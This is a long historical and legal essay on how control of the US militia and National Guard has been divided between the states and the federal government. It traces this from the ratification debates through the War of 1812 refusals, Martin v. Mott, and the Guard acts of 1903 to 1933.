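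Madison, Nicholas and Randolph all replied that, under the Constitution's text, Congress could govern only the part of the militia in federal service, so martial law could not apply to a farmer at home. Henry Lee, a veteran officer, told Mason that "organizing" was a military term that had nothing to do with punishment. Madison added that every state north of Maryland had a milder militia law than Virginia's and people there would not accept a harsher one, so Virginians could expect any federal change to favor them. Marshall thought that severe rules would provoke opposition in every state, and that Congress could always repeal them.

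The textual reply works well against the fear of martial law but less well against the objection to penalties for missing or disrupting ordinary drill. Rufus King had told the Philadelphia Convention that disciplining must involve penalties. Foreign Spectator, arguing against amendments to the clause, called punishments a necessary part of discipline and said that Congress's power to organize the militia would be "ridiculous" if only the states could punish. He doubted that fines would influence the rich and wanted absence to bring public disgrace. At least two supporters of the clause therefore shared Mason's reading, so he was not straining the text to frighten the delegates.

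Under the amendment that Virginia and North Carolina proposed, militiamen outside federal service would have faced only their own state's penalties, and martial law would have applied only in actual service during war, invasion or rebellion. The Fifth Amendment included part of this protection. Leider and Maggs describe it as requiring civilian law and civilian trials for militiamen except in active military service. The Fifth Amendment did not settle which government could set the fine for a missed muster.

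Others besides Nicholas thought that the opponents contradicted themselves by predicting both that Congress would abandon the militia and that it would work the men too hard. An Antifederalist passage in the University of Chicago Press' *Article 1, Section 8, Clause 15* argues that the predictions were consistent because a government could force the militia to serve when that was useful and disarm it when it stood in the way. This seems right, since both fears came from Congress's freedom under the clause to choose how much discipline to prescribe. Evidence that Congress would avoid one abuse would not show that it would avoid the other.

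### Would the men refuse?

The Federalists relied on the militiamen as well as their officers. Hamilton predicted that men sent on a distant expedition to enslave their countrymen would turn on the tyrants who had sent them. Madison expected any such abuse to arouse universal indignation. Henry was less confident, and argued that the people of France, Spain, Germany and Turkey had enslaved their own countries. Francis Corbin replied that those nations had known nothing of representative government. That may be true, but if the people's safeguard is elections rather than the army, it matters much less who appoints the officers.

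Unlike Henry, Martin thought that a militia under state control would resist. He claimed that some delegates in Philadelphia had openly wanted federal control because the states could otherwise use their militias to "thwart and oppose the general government." Madison's notes of the militia debates record no such statement, and Martin was a bitter opponent of the Constitution, so his account may be unreliable. He and Hamilton agreed that a capable militia under state officers would be a real obstacle to oppression, but they disagreed over whether Congress would allow one to exist. Martin also had to assume that men who would fight an oppressor if they were armed would be pleased when the government stopped arming them. That is quite plausible, because men would readily recognize an order to march against their neighbors as an abuse but would see a canceled muster as a day off.

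The critics' proposed remedies reflect the same view of the problem. Foreign Spectator collected the militia amendments from the state conventions and from the dissenting minorities in Pennsylvania and Maryland. These amendments would have let states arm militiamen if Congress neglected to, left peacetime penalties to the states, or limited how far and how long the militia could serve without a state's consent. New York's convention, for example, wanted to require its legislature's consent before militiamen served outside the state for more than six weeks. None of the amendments he listed would have strengthened the states' right to appoint officers.

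## Weak training rules and governors who refused the President's call, 1792 to 1827

Congress passed the first lasting militia laws in May 1792. They required most white men to own a musket and learn a common drill, but set no penalty for men who did neither. The Constitution's critics had predicted much the same neglect. The laws also let the President call these men into federal service. When President James Madison did so in 1812, the governors of Massachusetts, Connecticut and Rhode Island objected, and by 1827 the Supreme Court had answered only part of their argument.

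### The two laws of 1792

Henry Knox, George Washington's secretary of war, proposed dividing the militia by age and training the youngest men in special camps. As Daus recounts, Congress refused because of the cost, the loss of state control and the plan's resemblance to a standing army. Congress thereby avoided the select militia that the Federal Farmer had feared, but it was left with the general militia that Hamilton had thought too expensive to train. It passed no general militia law until after November 1791, when Native American forces destroyed much of the small regular army near the Wabash River.

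The law of 8 May 1792 enrolled white men of military age and required them to arm themselves. It exempted members of Congress, stagecoach drivers and ferrymen, among others. The state legislatures arranged the men in companies, regiments and larger units. Congress kept Steuben's drill regulations of 1779. A private therefore had to learn a federal drill, but his state decided how many days a year he practiced it.

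The law contained no fine for a man who failed to enroll, came without a musket or stayed away from drill. In *Houston v. Moore* (1820), Justice Bushrod Washington went through the federal militia laws one by one for the Supreme Court, and the only offense he listed for men outside federal service was failing to obey the President's orders. By leaving out fines, Congress avoided the old dispute over whether "disciplining" included penalties, but in practice the federal standard depended on each state's willingness to enforce it.

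Justice William Johnson wrote in the same case that if the states would not appoint officers or train their men, the Constitution gave Congress no power "to supply the deficiency." He thought the drafters had meant to make the federal government partly dependent on the states for the militia.

Under the law of 2 May 1792, the President could call forth as many militiamen as he judged necessary from the states nearest the danger if the country was invaded or in imminent danger of invasion. He could send his order to any militia officer without going through the governor. To use the militia against people who resisted federal law, he first needed a federal judge to notify him that the resistance was too strong for the courts and marshals. He then had to turn to the militia of the state concerned before calling on other states.

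### Pennsylvania in 1794

Western Pennsylvanians tested the second law within two years. They had long resisted a federal tax on whiskey, and in July 1794 at least five hundred militiamen besieged a tax official and ten soldiers in a house near Pittsburgh. Justice James Wilson would not certify the emergency until someone authenticated the reports of it. President Washington also needed Pennsylvania's officers to turn out their men, and he doubted they would. He met with Governor Thomas Mifflin and other state officials and agreed to wait while negotiators tried to end the uprising. Daus argues that Mifflin in effect imposed his preferences on the President.

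The delay did the government little harm. By the time some 13,000 militiamen from four states marched, public opinion had turned against the rebels, and the uprising collapsed without a battle. Some units came unwillingly. At Hagerstown, Maryland, militiamen drove their officers off the field, and the state had to send dragoons from Baltimore to restore order. Washington left the field command to Henry Lee, then governor of Virginia, so nobody had to decide whether a regular officer could command militia.

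James Monroe, as secretary of war, later cited this episode as proof that a President's call did not need a governor's consent. In the U.S. Senate's *Report of the Committee on Military Affairs* (1815), he wrote that Washington never asked Pennsylvania's governor to agree that an insurrection existed. Monroe was right about the law, but he left out that Washington bargained with Governor Mifflin because he thought it wiser not to act without him.

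### The laws of 1795 and 1808, and what they produced

In February 1795 Congress made the President's power permanent and dropped the requirement for a judge's certificate, so nobody outside the executive had to confirm that an emergency existed. The act otherwise repeated most of the earlier law. Justia's text of *Martin v. Mott*, the 1827 case that interpreted the act, quotes its penalties. A man who disobeyed the President's orders faced a fine of between one month's and one year's pay, and if he did not pay, a month in jail for every five dollars he owed.

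In 1808 Congress began to spend $200,000 a year on weapons for the militia. It divided the weapons among the states by the size of their effective militias, and the state legislatures made the rules for handing them out. By passing the law, Congress tacitly admitted that many men had not armed themselves. But the sum was small. In April 1812 Congress authorized the President to have the states hold 100,000 militiamen ready for service, and a year's money would have come to two dollars for each of them, with nothing left for the rest of the militia.

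Even in Massachusetts, a state proud of its militia, the system's results were mixed. On 25 April, Governor Elbridge Gerry, the former Convention delegate, ordered officers to select the state's share of the 100,000, which was 10,000 men. Two months later his successor, Caleb Strong, told a federal general that the returns had arrived only "in a very few instances." The general replied that ten brigades had now reported. These letters accompany Strong's *Speech of His Excellency Governor Strong* (October 1812). Strong claimed that Boston's militia could muster within an hour and that nearby towns could reinforce it within six, but he also told the legislature that the quartermaster general's returns would convince it of the need for more small arms and military stores.

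The men who served were also less typical of the public than the law suggested. Daus notes that many men hired substitutes, which made the militia disproportionately poor. In August 1814 a largely militia force broke at Bladensburg, Maryland, and the British then burned Washington. One defeat is weak evidence about the training rules, since regular troops also lost battles in this war, but a common drill was supposed to prevent defeats like this.

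In 1833, Story thought experience had shown the critics' alarm to be baseless. By then the militia followed the regular army's drill, but the rest of the 1792 system was still in force, and he called that system mild in its operation and satisfactory to the nation. His description answers George Mason's fear of cruel punishments but not Luther Martin's expectation that citizens would welcome neglect, because a neglected militia would also have seemed mild and satisfactory.

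### Massachusetts and Connecticut refuse

In 1812 the War Department planned to send regular troops north toward Canada and have militia guard the coast in their place. On 22 June, four days after the United States declared war on Great Britain, Major General Henry Dearborn asked Governor Caleb Strong of Massachusetts for 41 companies. Twelve were for Boston, eight for Rhode Island and the rest for smaller ports, many of them in Maine, which was then part of Massachusetts.

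Strong did not send them. He belonged to the Federalist Party, which opposed the war. His letter to Secretary of War William Eustis, printed with his speech, gave practical reasons. Coastal towns had asked him for weapons but not for troops, and the governor of Nova Scotia had forbidden raids on American territory. If Massachusetts had been in great danger, Strong added, the government would hardly have taken regular soldiers away from it to attack a distant province. Eustis had written that the danger of invasion had grown since the President gave his order. Strong pointed out that the order dated from 12 June, before the war had begun.

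Strong argued that, under the Constitution, Congress could not create the emergency by its own act. Dearborn seemed to assume that a declaration of war was enough to call out the militia. If so, Strong told the legislature, Congress could summon every militiaman in the country whenever it declared war, and keep them for six years as easily as for six months. He thought the Constitution provided the militia for sudden dangers the government could not foresee, not for offensive war.

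This argument had real force, because the companies guarding Boston would free regulars to invade Canada, which militiamen could not be made to do on the usual reading of clause 15. But the 1795 Act covered imminent danger as well as actual invasion, and a country at war with the world's strongest navy had good reason to expect attacks on its ports. Strong accepted that one stretch of coast was in danger. When people in Eastport and Robbinston, on the border with British New Brunswick, asked for protection from raiders, he put three companies into federal service there until the President directed otherwise.

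Strong also put two questions to his state's highest court. Three justices replied, and the others lived too far away to be consulted in time. Their opinion appears with *Governor Caleb Strong to Justices of the Supreme Judicial Court of Massachusetts* (August 1812).

He first asked whether a governor may decide for himself if one of the Constitution's three emergencies exists. The justices said yes. They reasoned that the Constitution did not give that decision to Congress or the President and did not forbid it to the states, so it belonged to the commander of each state's militia. If the President could decide, they said, the militia would be "in fact at his command." They expected no inconvenience from their reading, because an invasion or insurrection would be easy to recognize and governors would then obey promptly.

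The dispute before the justices was evidence against that prediction, since Strong and Eustis had considered the same coast and disagreed about the danger. The justices' reading of the text was also weak, because a power to call forth the militia is of little use if the governor who receives the call can decide there is no reason for it. The Antifederalists would also have had less need for their failed amendments requiring state consent, which Leider and Maggs recall for the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Armed Forces, if the original text had already given governors a veto.

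Strong also asked whether anyone except the President or a militia officer could command militia in federal service. The justices knew of no provision that allowed it. They reasoned that the President could act through the militia's own officers, but that if Congress could place the men under a regular officer, the states' right to appoint officers would be "nugatory," or worthless. They left it to others to decide who should command a combined army of regulars and militia in the President's absence, though they mentioned a single commander chosen by rank or two forces acting as allies.

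Connecticut made the same two claims, about emergencies and command. According to Kent's *Commentaries* (1826), its government also denied that federal authorities could detach privates from a company that already had its proper officers, fearing that this would eventually destroy the state militia. This objection fits clause 16, because a state gains little from choosing a captain if federal authorities can take away his men. Connecticut's legislature formally endorsed the first two claims, so the refusal was not only the governor's decision.

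### The federal reply

Madison told Congress in November 1812 that if states could frustrate his authority by refusing his call for militia, Americans were "not one nation for the purpose most of all requiring it." Monroe answered the governors in a letter to the U.S. Senate in February 1815. If a call depended on their assent, he wrote, they could defeat it by denying that the emergency existed. The country would then have to rely on standing armies, the outcome the militia was supposed to prevent.

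Monroe also read the phrase "repel Invasions" broadly, as an example of Congress's power to use the militia in war and not as a limit to cases where an enemy had landed. This came close to confirming Strong's fear, since on that reading a declaration of war would be nearly enough by itself to justify calling out the militia.

Both sides were right about the danger in the other's position. If governors decided whether an emergency existed, the President's call was little more than a request, and if the President decided, no one else could enforce the constitutional limits on calling the militia. Neither side proposed giving the decision to a third party, although Congress had done something like that in 1792, when it required a judge's certificate before the militia could act against resistance to federal law.

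Monroe had the stronger argument about command. The same clause makes the President commander in chief of both the army and the militia, and nobody thought he had to lead the army in person. Monroe added that militia officers would keep their posts under a regular general, with each colonel still commanding his regiment. But the articles of war ranked a regular officer above any militia officer of the same grade, whatever the dates of their commissions. A state-appointed colonel could therefore keep his regiment and still have to take orders from any regular colonel serving with him.

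Both sides compromised in practice. The federal government put the governor of New York in charge of a military district, and Monroe said that several other militia generals had received important commands. Daus notes that New England accepted General Thomas Cushing, a federal appointee with local loyalties, as commander of its militia. The objection to federal officers evidently depended in part on who the officer was.

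### Vermont's officers and New York's privates

In November 1813 Governor Martin Chittenden of Vermont ordered home a brigade of the state's militia serving at Plattsburgh, New York. He argued that the men could not lawfully serve outside Vermont. The brigade's officers refused in writing, saying he had no authority over them while they were in federal service.

Edmund Randolph had predicted that militia officers would favor the government that appointed them, but these officers, whom Vermont had appointed, sided with the President against their governor. One reason may be that Chittenden had taken office only weeks before, after a governor who supported the war, so officers could be loyal to Vermont without being loyal to him. The Constitution also supported the officers, because it puts militia in federal service under the President. Strong could withhold his companies because they had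 not yet entered that service, but Chittenden tried to recall troops already in it.

Some militiamen refused without a governor's support. At Queenston Heights in October 1812, New Yorkers would not cross the Niagara River into Canada, although their governor, Daniel Tompkins, supported the war. Leider and Maggs of the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Armed Forces report that some units believed such an invasion unconstitutional. By refusing, the men enforced a limit that no court was enforcing, much as Hamilton had expected militiamen to resist an abuse. They also left the Americans who had already crossed without the reinforcements they needed.

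### The Hartford Convention

By late 1814 the argument had moved from command to conscription. After the British burned Washington, Monroe proposed a draft of 100,000 men. New England Federalists met at Hartford, Connecticut, that December, and Daus quotes their complaint about laws that subjected the militia to "forcible drafts, conscriptions, or impressments" without constitutional authority. They urged the state legislatures to protect their citizens from such laws. A draft threatened the states more seriously than Dearborn's request had, because it could take men one by one into an army whose officers the President appointed. A governor could not protect those men by claiming the right to judge emergencies or by insisting on militia officers.

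Congress rejected Monroe's proposed draft, although opponents of the Hartford delegates controlled both houses. Peace came soon afterwards. In February 1815, the U.S. Senate's military committee condemned the three states' claims and warned that the states could revive them in another war, but it decided that peace had removed the immediate need for a law.

### *Houston v. Moore* and state punishment

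The dispute reached the Supreme Court only indirectly, through militiamen from states whose governors had cooperated. The first was Robert Houston, the Pennsylvania private. The Court upheld his state fine because he had never entered federal service. According to the Supreme Court of Pennsylvania's *Moore v. Houston* (1817), the fine was $96, and he sued over the goods a deputy marshal took from his store.

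Justice Washington's opinion for the Supreme Court distinguished setting a punishment from imposing it. Pennsylvania could not set its own penalty for ignoring the President's call, because Congress had already set one. But a state court-martial could impose the federal penalty, since Congress had not reserved these trials for federal courts-martial, though it was free to do so later.

This arrangement left some room for a state to protect its own men. Justice Washington thought an acquittal by a state court-martial would prevent a federal one from trying the man again. He doubted a governor could pardon a convicted man but did not rule it out, and said any such problem would be a reason for Congress to take the cases from the states. Johnson denied that a state acquittal could block a federal prosecution, and thought a state that only pretended to help would soon be found out.

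None of this settled the dispute with New England, because Pennsylvania had tried to make its men obey the call. The Court therefore did not have to decide whether a governor could reject a call, or who could command the men once they arrived. Kent wrote that the case did not resolve the disputed questions, although he thought one judge's opinion went far toward destroying the states' claims.

### *Martin v. Mott* and who judges the emergency

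*Houston v. Moore* also left doubt about federal trials. In July 1814 the War Department had invited certain governors to organize their quotas of militia, and the governors had then given the orders. In *Courts-Martial*, an 1821 opinion, Attorney General William Wirt considered the case of Cyprian Elton, a New Yorker who had refused to march. Wirt concluded that Elton had disobeyed his governor, not the President, so he had broken no federal law and a federal court-martial could not fine him. But Wirt thought the Supreme Court might disagree, and he suggested bringing it a case.

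Jacob Mott's case raised the same problem. Mott, a New York farmer, had failed to report in 1814. Berns-Zieve (2016) recounts that a court-martial fined him $96 in 1818, a deputy marshal seized some of his property, and two New York courts sided with Mott when he sued to get it back. The Supreme Court unanimously reversed them in 1827.

Justice Story wrote that the authority to decide whether an emergency has arisen "belongs exclusively to the President" and that the President's decision is "conclusive upon all other persons" (Justia's text). He relied partly on the wording of the 1795 Act, which let the President call as many men as he judged necessary and provided no appeal. When a law lets someone act on his own opinion of certain facts, Story wrote, that person is the only judge of whether those facts exist.

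Story also argued that if a general could question whether there was an emergency, so could every private, and an enemy might strike while they weighed the evidence. An officer who obeyed the President could later be sued and have to prove the emergency to a jury, even though some of the proof might be a state secret. Story admitted that a President could abuse the power, but he trusted frequent elections and a watchful Congress to prevent it.

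He also rejected the distinction that had troubled Wirt. A presidential request for militia was legally an order, even if it went to a governor first. A man who ignored the governor's resulting instructions could therefore be guilty of disobeying the President.

The argument from obedience is much stronger against a private than against a governor. Strong's letter disputing the danger delayed the call, but it did not stop a regiment during a battle. Story's rule still covers everyone, so it contradicts the Massachusetts justices' claim that governors may judge the emergency. Because Governor Tompkins had complied with the call for New York's militia, the Court did not have to decide what the government could do about a governor who refused. Johnson had asked in 1820 what law provided a court-martial to try such a governor, and the Court did not answer that question in *Martin v. Mott*. The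 ruling also interpreted a statute, which suggests that Congress could have required a judge's certificate again. That point still matters in disputes over the National Guard.

The Court did not decide whether regular officers could command militia. A general in charge of a federal military district had convened the court-martial, but its members were militia officers, and Mott had never served under anyone in the field.

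| Objection to the federal call | Massachusetts justices, 1812 | *Houston v. Moore*, 1820 | *Martin v. Mott*, 1827 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Governors may judge whether an emergency exists | Accepted | Not decided | Rejected: under the 1795 Act, the President alone decides |
| Apart from the President, only militia officers may command militia in federal service | Accepted, but with no answer for a combined army | Not decided | Not decided |
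| Federal authorities may not separate privates from their company and its officers (Connecticut only) | Not asked | Not decided | Not decided |

### A check or a failed defense

The governors' refusals did little to restrain the war they opposed. Strong sent only three companies in the summer of 1812, but the War Department still ordered the regulars north, and the campaign against Canada went ahead. Dearborn warned that part of the coast would have less protection than was prudent, so the people most exposed by Strong's decision were his own citizens.

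In July 1814 Dearborn reported daily British raids on the Massachusetts coast and asked for about 1,300 militiamen. Between July and September the British took Eastport and Castine, and held much of eastern Maine until the peace. Strong had assured Eustis in 1812 that Castine had enough militia to defend itself. The three companies Dearborn had wanted there probably would not have saved the town, since militia with muskets could not keep a fleet from landing troops. New England's governors did call out men when they themselves saw a danger, and Monroe acknowledged in his letter to the U.S. Senate that they put some of these men into federal service.

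The federal government's restraint is better evidence of a check. The 1795 Act allowed Madison to bypass the governors and send orders directly to their colonels, but Johnson wrote in *Houston v. Moore* that he believed the government had never done this when it called out militia for general defense. He attributed this to trust in the states' integrity. Another likely reason is that every New England colonel who received such an order would have held a state commission and lived among people who disliked the war. If so, state appointment strengthened the governors' position even though no colonel had to refuse an order. Vermont's governor lost that advantage once the men were in federal service and their officers were willing to stay.

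Daus concludes that the militia checked the President too well, and that the better it did so, the less able it was to meet an emergency. This overstates the check in 1812, because the governors could withhold their own men but could not prevent the federal government from looking for others. In December 1812 Monroe proposed a one-year volunteer force for the next campaign. The President would choose its colonels with the Senate's consent, and the colonels would recommend prominent local men as their other officers, subject to the President's approval. Monroe wanted regiments of "neighbors, friends, and brothers," much like the militia, except that no state would appoint their officers.

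## How federal money and federal approval of officers changed the division, 1861 to 1933

In April 1861 Abraham Lincoln called for 75,000 militiamen to put down the Southern rebellion, and the governors of six slave states refused. *Martin v. Mott* had made the President the only judge of whether an emergency existed, but no law gave him a way to make a governor comply. Four of the six states then joined the Confederacy and took their militias with them. Edmund Randolph had predicted in 1788, as a reassurance, that officers would side with the government that appointed them.

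Over the next seventy years Congress let governors keep the right to appoint militia officers, but it added federal pay, a federal test and a second, federal commission. By 1933 a state appointment was worth much less without them.

### Governors' colonels in a federal army

The loyal states' militias could not fight a long war, because the 1795 Act let the President keep a militiaman for only three months in any year. In July 1861 Congress authorized 500,000 volunteers under its power to raise armies. On the usual reading, clause 16 did not govern such a force, so Congress could have let the President choose every officer. But it let the governors commission officers up to the rank of colonel, while the President appointed the generals with the Senate's consent. Madison had proposed almost the same split for the militia in 1787 and lost. The governors soon gained the power to fill vacancies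 too, so a captain serving in Virginia under a federal general still depended on his governor for promotion.

Governors needed commissions to offer the men who recruited for them. A lawyer or politician who signed up a hundred neighbors expected to be their captain, and in many companies the men elected their officers and the governor confirmed the result. Patronage also affected how the army replaced its losses. A governor could hand out more than thirty commissions when he raised a new regiment but none when he sent recruits to an old one. William T. Sherman recalled in his *Memoirs* (1875) that most states sent new regiments but Wisconsin kept its old ones full, and that his army therefore counted a Wisconsin regiment as equal to an ordinary brigade.

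Governors sometimes chose officers better than the War Department did. In May 1861 Ulysses S. Grant, a former regular officer, wrote to the department offering to serve and got no answer. A few weeks later Governor Richard Yates of Illinois made him colonel of a regiment, replacing a man who could not control it.

Congress dealt with incompetent volunteer officers through examining boards. Under the July 1861 law, a general commanding a department or a separate army could have three to five officers examine any volunteer officer's ability and conduct. If they reported against him and the President approved, the officer lost his commission. James McPherson writes in *Battle Cry of Freedom* (1988) that hundreds of officers were soon discharged or resigned to avoid an examination. The boards let the federal government remove an officer a governor had appointed, but the governor still chose the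 replacement. From 1863 the War Department tried a stricter method in the regiments of Black soldiers that it raised itself, appointing nearly all their officers and requiring applicants to pass a board first.

Volunteer officers caused more trouble through incompetence than through disloyalty. Governor Horatio Seymour of New York opposed both emancipation and the draft, yet New York's regiments kept fighting. William Hesseltine argued in *Lincoln and the War Governors* (1948) that the governors steadily lost power to the President during the war. Northern officers, like Vermont's in 1813, obeyed the President when they supported his war, whatever their governor thought. Southern militia officers had mostly agreed with their governors. In both cases, it is hard to separate the effect of the appointment from the effect of the officers' own opinions.

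The evidence about competence is also biased. *The Citizen-Soldier Under Federal and State Law* (Whisker 1992) traces the standard account of the militia's poor record to Emory Upton, a regular officer who wrote against relying on it. Upton's work influenced later historians and Elihu Root, who helped reform the militia as secretary of war from 1899 to 1904. Sherman was also a professional soldier. The two men's complaints about new regiments and untrained colonels may be accurate, but both had a professional interest in making them.

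### Free rifles and paid camps, 1903

The Guard's own officers campaigned for a new law. The Interstate National Guard Association's *The "Dick" Bill and Comments* (1902) promoted a bill to replace what it called the archaic laws of 1792. The bill took its name from the association's president, General Charles Dick of Ohio, and Congress passed it in January 1903.

U.S. Congress' *An Act To promote the efficiency of the militia* (1903) divided the militia into two classes. The organized militia, or National Guard, consisted of the uniformed companies that shared in a yearly federal grant, the successor to the 1808 weapons money. All other men liable for service became the Reserve Militia and did not have to drill. The National Guard was close to the small trained corps that Hamilton had recommended and the Federal Farmer had feared, although it grew out of existing state volunteer companies.

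The federal government gave the Guard modern magazine rifles without charging the states and paid the men for time in camp. In return, the Guard had five years to adopt the organization, weapons and discipline of the federal army. Each company had to assemble at least 24 times a year and spend at least five consecutive days in camp or on practice marches. The Secretary of War could release the camp pay only after an inspection found a state's troops sufficiently armed, uniformed and equipped for the field.

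Control over arming changed the most. Congress had always had the power to arm the militia, but the 1792 law had left militiamen to buy their own muskets. Now the rifles remained federal property, and governors had to account for them every year. Congress could require this because clause 16 lets it arm the militia and because it may decide what its money buys. The states still conducted the training, but Congress now set a minimum amount.

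Federal supervision was light. A governor could excuse any company from the drills and the camp, a militia officer could do a company's yearly inspection, and a regular officer assigned to help a state had to leave if the governor asked. The law also left governors as free as before to choose Guard officers. It set up boards to examine candidates for commissions in future volunteer forces, but exempted regiments whose officers a governor appointed.

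### Service abroad, 1908

The 1903 Act limited a call to nine months. In May 1908 Congress dropped that limit and let the President set how long militiamen would serve, "either within or without the territory of the United States," though not past the end of a man's enlistment. U.S. Congress' *An Act To further amend the Act entitled “An Act to promote* (1908) also weakened a safeguard dating from the early republic. Only militia officers had sat on courts-martial that tried militiamen in federal service, but now they needed only to be a majority.

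The states and the Guard got concessions in exchange. The President now had to send his orders through the governor instead of directly to any militia officer, as earlier laws had allowed. He also had to call the Guard before raising volunteers, so that newly appointed colonels would not go to war ahead of Guard officers. The Secretary of War could spend up to $2 million a year on the Guard's equipment without deducting it from the states' allotments, and Congress gave him a board of five Guard officers to consult.

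Clause 15 was a poor basis for the change to calling forth because the clause's three purposes mostly concern troops at home. In 1912 Attorney General George Wickersham advised that, regardless of the 1908 Act, the President could not send militia into a foreign country as part of an occupying army. To have the Guard fight abroad, Congress needed a different constitutional power.

### Federal tests and a power to draft, 1916

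Congress found that power in the clause that lets it raise armies. The National Defense Act of June 3, 1916, authorized the President to draft any or all Guard members whenever Congress had approved the use of more troops than the regular army could supply. When drafted, the men would "stand discharged from the militia" and become ordinary federal soldiers, so the three purposes in clause 15 and the state appointment of officers in clause 16 would no longer apply to them. The President would appoint their officers from among the drafted men and fill later vacancies. For drafted regiments, this settled the old question of who replaces a colonel in federal service.

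The President could still call the Guard forth as militia. The Act made members subject to the army's laws from the time the call required them to respond, rather than from their arrival at the rendezvous. Justice Washington had written in *Houston v. Moore* that Congress could set a starting point earlier than arrival.

Guard officers also had to take a new oath to defend both the federal and the state constitution and to obey "the orders of the President of the United States and of the governor." The oath did not specify whom to obey if their orders conflicted.

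The most important change for the governors was that a new Guard officer had to pass a test of "physical, moral, and professional fitness" before three officers whom the Secretary of War chose from the regular army, the Guard or both. He also had to come from one of several listed groups, such as serving guardsmen, former regular officers and graduates of colleges that taught military science. Congress did not forbid governors to commission men who did not meet these requirements, but the Act would not apply to such men, so they could not draw federal pay or hold a place in the federally supported Guard.

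This wording helped Congress avoid an open conflict with clause 16. The test can be defended as part of organizing the militia, since the power to decide that a regiment needs a colonel plausibly includes the power to set what a colonel must know. Congress may also decide whom it pays. But three federal appointees now judged each officer individually, and the test covered every rank, while Madison's failed amendment of 1787 had concerned only generals. The states still chose their officers, but they no longer made the final decision on whether those choices counted. For a state that could not afford a separate force, the condition was almost a ban on appointing officers who failed the test.

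The federal government could keep a governor's candidate out of the Guard, but removing an officer as unfit still required the governor's agreement. If a board of three senior officers found an officer unfit, he lost his post only when "the official authorized to appoint such an officer" approved the finding.

Congress defined the Guard's discipline, "which includes training," more broadly than Madison and Rufus King had considered when they argued over the word, and required it to follow the regular army's system. The states still carried out the training, as clause 16 requires, but decided much less of it. Each year, every company had to hold 48 assemblies of at least an hour and a half and spend 15 days in field training. According to the National Guard's history of the Act, this doubled the number of drills and tripled the length of the annual camp. Only the Secretary of War could now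 excuse a company. Regular officers inspected every state's Guard each year, and their reports helped determine which units and men counted as part of it.

Money made the rules effective. A captain received $500 a year, and a private who attended all 48 drills earned a quarter of a regular's starting pay. Under section 116, the President could bar a state's Guard from all or part of its federal aid if the state failed to comply with the Act or its regulations by a deadline he set. A state also needed his consent to disband a unit that had received federal pay. But the Act's stated remedy for disobedience was to withhold money, which is a weak threat against a state that no longer wants the unit.

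The Act put drill, equipment and wartime service under national control, but in peacetime the governors still appointed the officers, gave them orders and had to approve their removal as unfit. FindLaw's *Militias and the Constitution* therefore overstates the change in peacetime command when it describes the Act as bringing an almost purely state institution under national control.

### The draft of 1917 and the rulings of 1918

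President Woodrow Wilson drafted the whole Guard into federal service on August 5, 1917, four months after the United States entered the First World War. After that, state appointment did little to protect Guard generals from losing their commands. Major General John O'Ryan of New York was the only Guard general to command his division throughout the war.

The Supreme Court upheld the general draft of civilians in January 1918, in the *Selective Draft Law Cases*. Men who had failed to register argued, among other things, that Congress could compel military service only through the militia and only for its three purposes. Chief Justice Edward White rejected this for a unanimous Court. He reasoned that the power to raise armies was complete in itself and that the militia clauses did not limit it. In his view, the states controlled the militia only to the extent that Congress had not used its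 army power, and Congress could use that power until no state control remained. That May, in *Cox v. Wood*, the Court applied the same reasoning to a drafted man who argued that he could not be made to serve abroad.

None of these men challenged the draft of the Guard under the 1916 Act, but the Court's reasoning applies to it too. If Congress can draft any citizen into the army, it can draft one who belongs to a state regiment. Governor Caleb Strong had worried in 1812 that a declaration of war would let Congress summon the whole militia. After 1918 Congress could draft the same men without summoning any militia, and a governor's opinion about the emergency had no legal bearing on the draft.

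White's argument is strong on the text of the army clause, which contains no exception for militiamen. It is less convincing on why the drafters of 1787 spent two days dividing control of the militia. If Congress could always draft militiamen into the army, the states' right to appoint their officers protected nothing in a major war. New Englanders had made that point about Monroe's proposed draft in 1814, and Congress did not enact the draft.

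### Two memberships, 1933

The 1917 draft discharged guardsmen from the militia, and the 1916 Act made no provision for returning them, so the states had to rebuild their forces after the war.

U.S. Congress' *An Act To amend the National Defense Act of June 3, 1916* (1933) solved this by giving each guardsman two memberships. He joined both the National Guard of his state, which remained militia under clause 16, and the National Guard of the United States, a new reserve of the Army. In peacetime he trained and served as a member of the state Guard. If Congress declared a national emergency and authorized more troops than the regular army had, the President could order the reserve to active duty. The guardsman was then relieved of state duty until his release from active duty. The Act also required the Army to keep units together as far as practicable. The Supreme Court approved this dual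 enlistment in *Perpich*, as FindLaw notes.

Officers now held two appointments. A governor appointed a man to the state force, a federal board examined him, and once he had federal recognition the President could appoint him to the same rank in the reserve. The President needed the Senate's consent to appoint generals. An officer kept his state appointment when he received the reserve one, which lasted only as long as his federal recognition.

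The 1933 Act also took away the governor's veto over the removal of unfit officers. The Secretary of War appointed the board that investigated an officer, and the President approved its findings. An officer who lost recognition this way left both the federal reserve and his state's Guard, and the official who had appointed him had to issue his discharge certificate. A state could still dismiss its officers under its own laws, so either government could now remove an officer whose service had required the approval of both.

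The states gained a share in writing the rules. Committees of the General Staff, the Army's planning body, prepared the Guard's policies on organization and training. The Act required half of each committee's members to come from the Guard, chosen from lists that governors submitted. The President also had to choose the chief of the National Guard Bureau, the War Department office that dealt with the states, from officers whom governors had recommended. He could not change the type of a unit that lay wholly within one state without the approval of that state's governor. Mason's plan of 1787 had given the rules to the federal government and the officers to the states, but by 1933 both levels of government had a part in each.

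| Power in the original division | Position after 1933 | Legal route |
|---|---|---|
| Calling forth | Three purposes for militia; none of those limits for the same people ordered to duty as Army reservists | Army power, through dual enlistment |
| Organizing | Army pattern, with a governor's veto over some changes to units | Clause 16, with a concession by statute |
| Arming | Federal equipment that remained federal property | Clause 16 and federal spending |
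| Appointing officers | State appointment, federal test, then a second appointment by the President | Conditions on federal status, and the army power |
| Training | States conducted it; Washington fixed the amount and inspected the results | Clause 16 and conditions on aid |
| Command in ordinary times | Governor | Unchanged |

### How a Guard officer is made today

Under Title 32 of the U.S. Code, the process still begins when a state appoints someone to fill a vacancy in a federally recognized unit. That person must have the qualifications that the Secretary of the Army or the Air Force sets for the rank, branch and post. A board of three commissioned officers then examines the candidate's physical, moral and professional fitness. The Secretary selects the board from the regular force, the Guard's federal reserve or both, so all three members can be guardsmen.

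The board may also examine a candidate before a state appoints them. If it finds the candidate qualified, the chief of the National Guard Bureau may issue a certificate. A state that appoints the candidate within two years can rely on federal recognition with no further examination except a physical one. Certain officers who already hold the same rank in a federal reserve can skip the board examination.

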